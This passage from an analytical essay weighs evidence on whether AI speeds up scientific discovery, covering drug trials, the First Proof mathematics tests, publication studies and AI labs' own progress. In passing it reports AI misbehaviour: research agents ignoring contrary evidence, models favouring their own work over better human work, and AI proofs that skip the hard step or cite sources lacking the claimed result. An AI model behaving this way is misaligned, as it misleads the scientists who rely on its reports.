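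Robin's agent calculated that ripasudil increased the clearing of beads 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment gave 1.75-fold. The version in *Nature* gives 1.89-fold. The agent and the human analysis both found that the drug worked, but an error as large as the agent's could easily lead a laboratory to pursue the wrong candidate. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) reports that, on a test of its skills, the agent scored 47.9% on biostatistics and only 15.3% on bioinformatics, which requires longer chains of reasoning. The models behind Robin date from early 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

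The step from Y-27632 to ripasudil was also short. Both drugs block the same enzyme, and Robin's search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps this kind of cell clear debris. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine points out that the confirmed ideas from both systems mostly recombine published facts. Such ideas can still be useful. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that might prevent hearing loss. Biologists understood how it worked by 2010, but discovered its effect on hearing only ten years later, through a mass screening.

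*Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) describes a later, more original proposal that an experimental compound called KL001 could help the cells clear debris by changing their daily rhythm. As far as the team knows, nobody had proposed this mechanism before. The team also confirmed some of its results in cells taken directly from human retinas, which resemble those in a patient's eye more closely than standard laboratory cells do.

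Robin's developers estimate that it cut the time spent thinking in one research cycle from about 900 hours to less than two. Most of the saving comes from reading. They assume that a person would need 540 hours to read 551 papers, or about an hour each, but a specialist would already know some of them and skim many others. The estimate also leaves out the laboratory work. The cells had to grow for more than a week before each test, and faster reading did not shorten that wait.

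The test also does not show how much better Robin's choices were than anyone else's. The researchers could have let an eye specialist choose drugs for the same number of tests, or picked 15 drugs at random from those that affect similar cells. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether one success among the first five drugs is a high rate for this kind of test.

### Leads without a laboratory test

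OpenAI's project on brain disease is at an earlier stage than either of these, because researchers still had to test its new leads when Smith wrote about it in October 2026. The agents' agreement with earlier human analyses makes the leads more credible, but testing them requires disrupting a gene in a fresh batch of cells and checking whether the explanation predicts the result.

OpenAI's work with Ginkgo on making proteins without living cells had a narrower aim, but it is stronger evidence about AI's practical value because the laboratory tested every recipe it counted and the cost of production is easy to measure. Both projects suggest that AI can now keep a laboratory supplied with reasonable ideas, but it is harder to know how many of those ideas will work in people.

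### Drugs in clinical trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in patients and helps set the dose. Phase 3 tests the benefit in a larger group, usually several hundred or thousand people.

The best-known AI drug is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills patients within a few years. One of Insilico's programs selected an enzyme called TNIK as the target, and another designed a molecule to block it. The company says this took 18 months and ended in early 2021.

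In a Phase 2 trial that Insilico reported in 2025, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The difference is large for this disease, but each group had fewer than 20 patients. Two earlier drugs, pamrevlumab and zinpentraxin alfa, also looked promising in Phase 2 but failed in Phase 3.

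Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. If things go well, the lead investigator expects approval in three to four years, in 2029 or 2030. That would be about ten years after the search for a target began. If AI had chosen the target and designed the molecule in a day, patients would receive the drug only a year and a half sooner.

AI saves some time before trials begin. According to ITIF, Boston Consulting Group found that 5 of 15 AI-assisted candidates entered trials in under four years, compared with the usual five to six. The other ten took four years or more, and companies may have started with their easiest projects.

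A higher success rate would matter more than a faster start. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered drugs that had finished each phase by the end of 2023:

| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Usual rate in the industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | about 52% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | about 29% |

If these rates held, 35% of AI drugs would pass both phases and qualify for Phase 3, compared with about 15% of other drugs. But the Phase 2 figure comes from only ten drugs and is statistically compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%, so AI might not have improved this phase.

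AI should help more in Phase 1, because programs can learn from large datasets which molecules are likely to be toxic or to break down too quickly. Phase 2 depends more on whether the researchers chose the right target, and there is much less data on what happens when a drug blocks a given protein in a patient. The company Recursion used AI analysis of cell images to find REC-994, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. The drug was safe in Phase 2, but Recursion dropped it in 2025 because longer treatment did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

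In December 2025, by contrast, the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib succeeded in two Phase 3 trials against psoriasis. Its designers used physics simulations and machine learning to find a molecule that blocks one enzyme very selectively. Another company already had an approved drug against the same enzyme, so the target was known to work. Zasocitinib shows that computer-designed molecules can succeed in trials, but rentosertib is the better test of whether AI can also choose a new target.

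The number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year has stayed roughly steady for a decade while research spending has grown. This is not yet strong evidence against AI, because most of the drugs approved in that period entered development before today's AI methods existed. Drugs developed with AI that began trials in 2026 would not normally reach patients before the 2030s.

### Physics: accurate predictions, no new framework

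In physics, Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI has repeated the history of the field in reverse. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles. Kepler found formulas for the planets' orbits, and Newton then found principles from which the formulas followed. Early discovery programs such as BACON searched for explicit formulas, as Kepler had. The most prominent recent systems, including AlphaFold and the AI weather models, are closer to the ancient astronomers' methods, because they predict accurately without producing a law that a person can read.

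Shalyt and colleagues attribute the trend to developers' choices, since accurate predictions are useful and large neural networks are good at producing them. Other programs still look for formulas, and one found a formula that uses the mass of surrounding cosmic structures to predict how concentrated dark matter is. Neural networks have also filled in missing whole numbers in the long expressions that describe particle collisions.

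But no AI has produced a new framework. Einstein arrived at general relativity by starting from principles and searching for years for a theory that obeyed them, not by fitting a curve to measurements. Shalyt and colleagues think that training pushes language models away from this approach, because it rewards answers that sound reasonable to people who share a field's current opinions. Models tend to change their answers when they detect that most experts disagree.

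The rival explanation is that physics lacks decisive data, which limits humans and AI alike. Physicists expect the effects of quantum gravity to become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than those of the largest particle accelerator. They have proposed several theories of quantum gravity, including string theory, but no experiment has been able to distinguish between them. An AI could propose another, but nobody would know whether it was right. Some areas may also have no simple theory to find. Many of physics' great successes came from problems in which large-scale behaviour hardly depends on small-scale details, but in a complicated solid or a living cell the two often cannot be separated.

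A lack of data helps explain why nobody has confirmed a new framework in physics, but it is a weaker explanation for why AI has not proposed a serious candidate. Physicists already have observations that their best theory cannot explain, such as neutrino masses and the motions they attribute to dark matter. A theory that explained several of these with few assumptions would attract attention before anyone built a new experiment. General relativity did so in 1915, when it explained a shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

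AI's failure so far is also less informative than it sounds, because models that can work on a hard theoretical problem for days are very recent, and human physicists have tried for 50 years without finding a successor to their own frameworks.

### The case against autonomous AI scientists

Bisht and colleagues argue that today's AI agents are useful as assistants but are not built to do natural science on their own, from choosing a problem to interpreting the experiment. They exempt mathematics because a proof checker can find an error within seconds. An attempt to make a new material can take months, and an expert still has to interpret the result.

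Critics first object that people choose the problems. MatterGen will design a crystal for whatever property a chemist requests, but the chemist has to decide whether solid batteries most need better conductivity, a longer life or easier manufacture. People also choose the problems for GNoME and Robin. This objection matters less when judging how much AI can contribute, since a system that solved problems people set could still cure diseases. Many human scientists also spend their careers on questions that someone else chose.

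The argument about training data is stronger. Journals rarely publish failed experiments, and much practical knowledge never gets written down, such as which recipes work only after an adjustment. In 2016 chemists trained a program partly on failed reactions from old laboratory notebooks. The conditions it chose for making new crystals succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those chosen by experienced chemists. This shows that the missing knowledge matters, but also that laboratories can supply it, and robotic laboratories record their failures automatically.

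Bisht and colleagues also suspect that training on human preferences makes models' ideas too similar. To test this, they gave 12 models from four developers the text of 102 papers on materials and biology, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses per paper. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity for the materials papers was 0.72 between answers from the same model and 0.64 between answers from different developers' models. Ten hypotheses from a single model had about as much variety as 2.9 completely different ones. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised that to only 3.6.

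A laboratory that consults several models should therefore not treat their agreement as independent confirmation. The experiment compared the models only with one another, so it does not show whether their suggestions vary less than people's. Ten scientists who had all just read the same paper might also suggest similar next steps. Preference training may not be the cause of the similarity, since the models also learned from much the same literature.

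The most worrying evidence concerns how agents respond to results. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ríos-García and others of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their conclusions because of contrary evidence in only 26%. Some discoveries depend on taking an unexpected measurement seriously, as Dan Shechtman did in 1982 when he saw a diffraction pattern that crystallographers believed to be impossible. He later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery, although many of his colleagues rejected it for years.

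But the same study undermines the claim that larger and better models will not close the gap. The choice of underlying model explained 41.4% of the variation in success, while the surrounding software, such as memory and tools, explained 1.5%. Adding software to a weak model is therefore unlikely to help much, but replacing the model might. Bisht and colleagues reply that a more capable model trained on the same published successes would still lack data on failures. Their argument supports collecting different data, but it doesn't settle how much a better model could learn from its own experiments.

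Bisht and colleagues' conclusion is about autonomy, but AI can contribute substantially without it. AlphaFold did so while people chose the problem, supplied the data and used the results. Autonomy matters more for speed because, as in Jones's model, every step that still needs a person limits how much faster research can go. Bisht and colleagues want autonomous systems eventually, and propose that AI agents register each hypothesis in a public archive before testing it. Agents could do this automatically. The archive would preserve the failures that journals leave out and show how many ideas an AI system had tried before one worked, which companies seldom publish.

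## Tests with withheld answers and controlled comparisons

A list of AI's successes does not show how often it succeeds, because companies rarely announce failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They draw on Terence Tao's lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) and share his complaint that companies often leave out what the attempts cost and how much mathematicians steered the model.

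A model may also have read the answer. For instance, the ten Erdős problems that GPT-5 supposedly solved in 2025 already had solutions online. A fair test needs problems whose answers nobody has published, and the testers have to choose the problems in advance and report every result.

### First Proof's unpublished lemmas

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet published. Each answer had a proof of roughly five pages or less (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Most of the questions came from lemmas, small steps in longer papers, and many would not have been worth publishing alone. The mathematicians encrypted the answers and released them about a week later.

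Anyone could enter, and nobody graded the entries formally. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two passed expert review. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same questions and estimated that five or six of its proofs were probably right. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the organisers solved them.

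Together, the entrants solved at least six of the ten problems, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. But the organisers found some of the proofs nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much help mathematicians had given.

For a second round, in June, they ran the AI systems themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Mathematicians contributed new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried the problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. This screening probably made the test harder than an average set of lemmas. Four systems then had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human input. Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions without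 knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless, or if its faults were so easy to repair that the referee would not need to see the correction.

Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best of four systems got six or seven problems right, and that the four together solved seven. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

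### What the systems could and couldn't prove

How long a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. A problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, and one system solved it by a different route, which impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, which had taken Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time.

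AI did best when the literature contained a similar proof. Richard Schwartz had spent about four years, off and on, working out how short a strip of paper can be if you twist it and join its ends into a Möbius band. For First Proof he contributed a variant that his published theorem did not cover. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and some copied his labels for parts of the figure without crediting him. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, so the result is better evidence of skill in finding and adapting arguments than of originality.

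The system ProofCouncil showed both strengths and weaknesses on a problem about weighted coins. The weights add up to 1, and each coin lands heads with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the coins showing heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p. The contributors' main idea was to connect this to a conjecture almost 40 years old, which let them prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed the connection, but it proved the inequality for a family of much larger values, including 2/7, a result the referees judged new.

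Referees often found that the AI had proved the routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped the hardest one. Sometimes it cited a paper that did not contain the result it needed. A reader without specialist knowledge could easily miss these faults, because most of such a proof is correct.

### The October round

A third round took place in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks, so a system scored better by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each system.

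| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with help from Claude and Gemini | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, which anyone can download | 0 |

Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and was right on three of the five it attempted. Each of the ten was solved by at least one system.

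ProofCouncil is a *harness*, meaning software that calls models many times and checks their work. It solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, but it cost $1,888 to run instead of $36, or about $926 per extra solution. Another harness, MerLean, also used GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than the model alone.

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. That is weak evidence of progress, since the problems were different and a gap of two in ten could easily be due to chance. The fall in cost is clearer, from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model. Citations were still poor, and referees considered them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

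First Proof tests only the last stage of research, after people have chosen the question and the concepts. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues had no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, which they consider at least as important as proofs.

### Famous conjectures and random ones

A model's score depends heavily on how the testers pick the problems. GPT-6 Astra got seven out of ten in First Proof but solved only 3% of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, and four other models solved none. Thomas Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website, looking for the most interesting and difficult. Each model had a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem, had no internet access, and had to write its proof in Lean.

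The Lean requirement may have excluded some correct arguments, because a model must also prove any standard theorem it uses that is missing from Lean's library. The scores also date from September, before OpenAI's October release of 372 families of results. Still, a fixed list lets anyone calculate a success rate for a later model.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead sampled problems at random, taking one conjecture from each of 200 recent mathematics papers. Three GPT models tried the conjectures in turn, and the second and third also saw the earlier failed attempts. The models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the same model accepted 84% of these. If those judgments are correct, the models settled just over half of the conjectures. The typical attempt cost between $0.41 and $1.71.

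No specialist has checked those answers, and many are less impressive than a reader would expect from the total. One counterexample was a network with a single point. Whoever posed the conjecture had probably meant to exclude such a case and forgotten to say so. Some answers included a note that the counterexample refuted the conjecture exactly as stated, and many of those also included a suggested repair. An author would be glad of the correction, but few specialists would call it an advance. An AI reviewer judged that a specialist would routinely try about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two models. The third model's counterexamples usually took more work to find or justify.

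### Could an AI have discovered relativity?

Researchers can also withhold an answer by training a model only on texts from before the answer was discovered. Shalyt and colleagues suggest doing this for general relativity, with a cut-off of 1911, and Demis Hassabis has proposed the same test. Unlike First Proof, it would test whether AI can find a new framework.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a version of this test with a model called Machina Mirabilis. Hla trained the 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900, according to *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*. When Hla described the results of landmark experiments to the model, it sometimes answered that light consists of definite quantities of energy, and it also suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.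 But Hla thought the model was too small to reason meaningfully.

These answers are intriguing but weak evidence of discovery. A model that produces enough sentences about light will probably produce a few that resemble quantum theory, and a modern reader knows which ones to keep. Hla also gave away part of the answer by choosing the experiments, since a physicist in 1900 had to guess which of many unexplained results mattered.

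The model's failure to develop a full theory is even weaker evidence. Leading models are trained on roughly a thousand times as much text, and a model as small as Hla's would do poorly at advanced physics even if it were trained on modern textbooks. The training text for Hla's model also stopped before special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905 and needed for the general theory, so the model had more to work out than one trained on text up to 1911.

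A larger model, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English texts published before 1931. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* describes how Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine also trained a twin on modern text. The twin is a useful control because if both models fail the same reasoning problem, the old training text is probably not to blame. Talkie-1930 cannot rediscover relativity, because people had been writing about it for 15 years by 1930, but researchers could test the model on the neutron, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932.

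There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a much bigger model by present methods, and later knowledge easily leaks into the training data, for example through a modern introduction to a reprinted book. I would give weight to a failure only if the model had first shown it could do the physics of its own time, such as deriving the speed of light from Maxwell's equations.

### Trials with working scientists

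The most direct way to measure AI's value to scientists is to give it to some of them at random and compare their discoveries with those of the rest. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to have reported such an experiment. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described an unnamed American company that introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in randomly ordered groups. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

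Prominent economists praised the paper and newspapers covered it. In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Its figures can't be relied on, although they still appear in older articles about AI and science. The paper also claimed that the best scientists gained most because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing. This is plausible, which may be one reason so many people believed the paper, but the paper is not evidence for it.

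Sound randomised trials of working scientists are scarce, and the nearest good substitute is a trial of programmers. In 2025 Becker, Rush and colleagues at the research group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, though they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

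AI coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence of their effect in 2026. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant, because many claims about AI in science come from asking researchers how much time it saves them. Controlled trials are also becoming harder to run. When METR repeated the experiment, many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably removed the tasks where it helped most.

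In another trial, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks in biology in 2025. Half could use AI and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. These differences could be due to chance, and the trial provides little evidence about whether AI helps an experienced biologist choose a better experiment.

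### Finding what works and judging what matters

AI's advantage is clearest when a score shows whether a method has worked. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes a scored contest at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to reduce ten measurable faults in small AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

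That is a substantial result for a field Anthropic would like to automate. But people had chosen the ten faults and found ways to measure them, which is often much of the work. Agents can also try many methods and keep the best, so their success doesn't show that their typical idea is better than a typical human one.

In 2024 Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked specialists in language technology to grade research ideas without knowing who had written them. The specialists rated an AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, by 5.6 to 4.8 on a ten-point scale. The team then randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an AI's idea or a person's, and each spent more than 100 hours on the project. When reviewers saw the finished projects, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Both experiments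 used an AI model from 2024, so newer models might do better.

Models are also poor at predicting which proposals experts will prefer. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the best model may have been barely better than chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

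The labels in TASTE are opinions, however. An expert may dislike a proposal that would have worked, and the 77% shows that people often disagree too. Models can do much better when asked to predict results rather than opinions. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models and neuroscientists two versions of a paper's summary, one with the real finding and one with an altered finding. Models picked the real one 81% of the time, and neuroscientists 63%.

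Training may also improve how well models judge ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model on past comparisons between methods. The model correctly predicted which of two research ideas would score higher in 64% of cases, compared with 49% for human experts. Models without this training did no better than chance. The weakness at judging ideas may therefore be a practical limit, at least for predicting whether an idea will work. Judging whether an idea is worth pursuing is harder to teach, because nobody keeps a comparable record of the right answers.

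### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on whole pieces of research rather than single judgements. Its staff gave the models tasks from their own jobs, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they expect of an employee. In February 2026, one researcher gave AI three such tasks, and it failed all of them. By October, the best models were earning 65% of the available points on a larger set of tasks, as Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026).

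In November Epoch AI published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. A model can score highly and still fall short of that standard because a report can earn most of the points but miss the main finding. Epoch's staff may also be strict about work that they do themselves. Two Claude models did reach the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

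On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system meant to run unsupervised. An AI can write a hundred research plans in the time a person takes to write one, but the extra plans are useful only if someone can recognise the best. In mathematics, Lean can at least reject failed proofs, but research plans still have to be judged by a person, who can read only so many.

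## Publication records and the pace of AI laboratories

If AI makes individual scientists more effective, science as a whole should eventually advance faster. Two large studies have looked for signs of this in published papers. AI companies offer a more direct test, because they use AI heavily in their research and some have released measurements of their progress.

### Forty-one million papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise AI use from a paper's title and abstract, then compared its classifications with those of human experts. The model scored 0.875 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. It flagged about 311,000 papers as using AI, or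 0.75% of the total.

Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project of their own, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

But AI papers as a group covered fewer topics. Hao and colleagues used another language model to represent each paper as a point, with papers on similar topics close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. That distance was typically 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

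Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many groups work on the same popular problem without engaging with one another. They think the main reason is that AI is easiest to use where plenty of data already exists.

### Were the adopters already more productive?

The threefold difference in output probably overstates how much AI raised its users' output. In data like these, a researcher counts as an AI user after writing a paper that uses AI, and people who write more papers have more chances to do so. Suppose AI made no difference to anyone's output and each paper had a 1% chance of using it. A researcher with 30 papers would have a 26% chance of counting as a user, compared with 3% for a researcher with three papers. AI users would still look much more productive than everyone else.

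Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers. This comparison removes some of the bias, but a scientist who wins a large grant in mid-career may take up AI and publish more because of the money. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

The figures on topics need similar care because they compare AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Since AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, they can't have narrowed science as a whole by close to 5%. Papers that share a method may also cover a narrower range of topics for that reason alone. Papers that use electron microscopes, for example, contain little about earthquakes or hospital waiting times. The narrowing would matter more if AI spread to most papers and researchers kept concentrating on the areas with the most data.

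Most of the AI in this study is also old. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are good at recognising images. Large language models appear only in the last few years of the data. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in those years but describe that part of the analysis as preliminary, and it ends long before the mathematical results of 2026.

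### Two million preprints

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, focused on language models and collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before journal review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI writing, they asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and noted which words became more or less common. If a later abstract had a similar mix of words, a model had probably helped to write it. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the first such abstract onward.

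They then compared each adopter's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted AI. Adoption was associated with an increase in output of 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (mainly the social sciences).

Much of the gain probably came from easier writing. Paper output rose by 43% to 89%, depending on the archive, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with European names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Researchers who spend less time polishing their English have more time for research, but the extra papers need not contain any discoveries that AI made possible.

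Following the same authors over time is a better design than comparing users with non-users, but the timing of adoption can bias the results. The adoption date is the date of a paper, so authors are more likely to be counted as adopters when they are publishing a lot. Someone who finishes a long project and writes four papers about it in a few months might use a chatbot for the first of them. Their output would then appear to jump after adoption, even if the chatbot saved only a few days. The detector also misses authors who heavily edit the model's text.

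### Polished prose and weak research

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether good writing still indicates good research. They measured the complexity of the prose by the length of its words and sentences, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The researchers found the same pattern in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

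Given this reversal, editors can no longer use sophisticated prose as a quick sign of careful work, but the reversal doesn't establish that AI-assisted papers were worse on average. Publication is also an imperfect measure for such recent papers, since a preprint from early 2024 had only a few months to get through peer review before the data ended.

The same study found that adopters drew on a slightly wider literature. They were 12% more likely to cite books, and the papers they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and slightly less well known. This result and the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found may both hold despite the apparent conflict, because a researcher can read more widely and still choose a popular problem, and the two studies cover mostly different tools.

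### More papers and more progress

Neither study measured discoveries. In *Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that producing more papers is not the same as making more progress. The number of papers published each year doubles about every 12 years, yet they cited several measures by which progress has been flat or slowing, including research productivity, which has declined.

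One reason is limited attention. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and its specialists can read 100 of them closely. If AI raises output by half, the share they can read falls from 10% to less than 7%, and an important paper by an unknown author becomes easier to miss. Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, repeats Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison of raising output to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

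They also worry about errors. A common mistake in machine learning, called leakage, is to give a model information during training that it would not have in real use. For example, a program might seem to predict high blood pressure well because its data include whether the patient takes drugs for it. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 fields that together had found leakage in 294 papers. Scientists who can train a model without understanding it can make such mistakes faster.

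They also worry that accurate predictions can protect a bad theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept their predictions accurate by adding more circles to the planets' paths. AI might let scientists keep a bad theory for longer, because a neural network can make accurate predictions no matter which theory its users believe.

The argument explains why a 50% increase in papers may bring much less than a 50% increase in progress, but it does not establish that AI slows science down. Research productivity was falling long before chatbots, and several causes besides the growing number of papers could explain it. AI can also help with peer review, as Kusumegi and colleagues suggest, by checking methods and looking for inconsistencies before a human referee reads a paper. The argument is weakest in mathematics, where OpenAI's October papers answered questions people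 already considered important and computers can do much of the checking.

### Will scientists choose safer projects?

AI may also change which problems scientists choose. The economist Joshua Gans (2025) models this choice in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, an NBER working paper. He builds on a model in which questions lie along a line and scientists have answered some of them. People can guess the answers in between, but the guesses are poor in the middle of a wide gap. Answering a question close to existing knowledge therefore adds little, while answering a very distant one leaves a wide gap where guesses are unreliable.

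A simplified version, which ignores the cost of research, shows how AI changes the best step. Let a certain answer to every question in a stretch of length 1 be worth 1. If guesses get worse towards the middle of the gap in the way the model assumes, a step of length d is worth

d − d²/6

for steps of up to 4. The best step is 3, which is worth 1.5. Now suppose an AI can answer every question in a gap perfectly, provided the gap is no longer than L. A step of length L is then worth L.

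- If L = 1, using the AI is worth only 1, so the scientist ignores it and still takes a step of 3.
- If L = 2, a step of 2 is worth 2, which beats 1.5. The scientist becomes less ambitious.
- If L = 5, a step of 5 is worth 5. The scientist becomes more ambitious than before.

In the model, moderately capable AI makes research more cautious, while very capable AI makes it bolder. The crowding that Hao and colleagues found would fit the moderate case, but the supply of data explains it just as well. The model assumes that scientists choose projects for their value to society, though many choose projects that will get them a job. It also assumes that AI only fills gaps between human discoveries. By late 2026 AI systems were settling open problems themselves, so human ambition may limit the growth of knowledge less than the model implies.

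### Google DeepMind's two accounts

AI research is a good place to look for an early speed-up because its experiments run on computers, its researchers know the tools well, and its results are fairly easy to score.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

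The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account in an interview published on November 29. He said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

These accounts can both be true if AI research is getting harder, because AI could then contribute a great deal while the overall pace stayed the same. Chip companies similarly needed ever more researchers to keep up with Moore's Law. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. On whether progress had sped up, the October index is better evidence than a remark in an interview.

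### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR, the research group behind the trial of experienced programmers, examine its internal data and interview about 15 employees between August and October 2026. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR measured improvement with an index that combines many benchmark scores.

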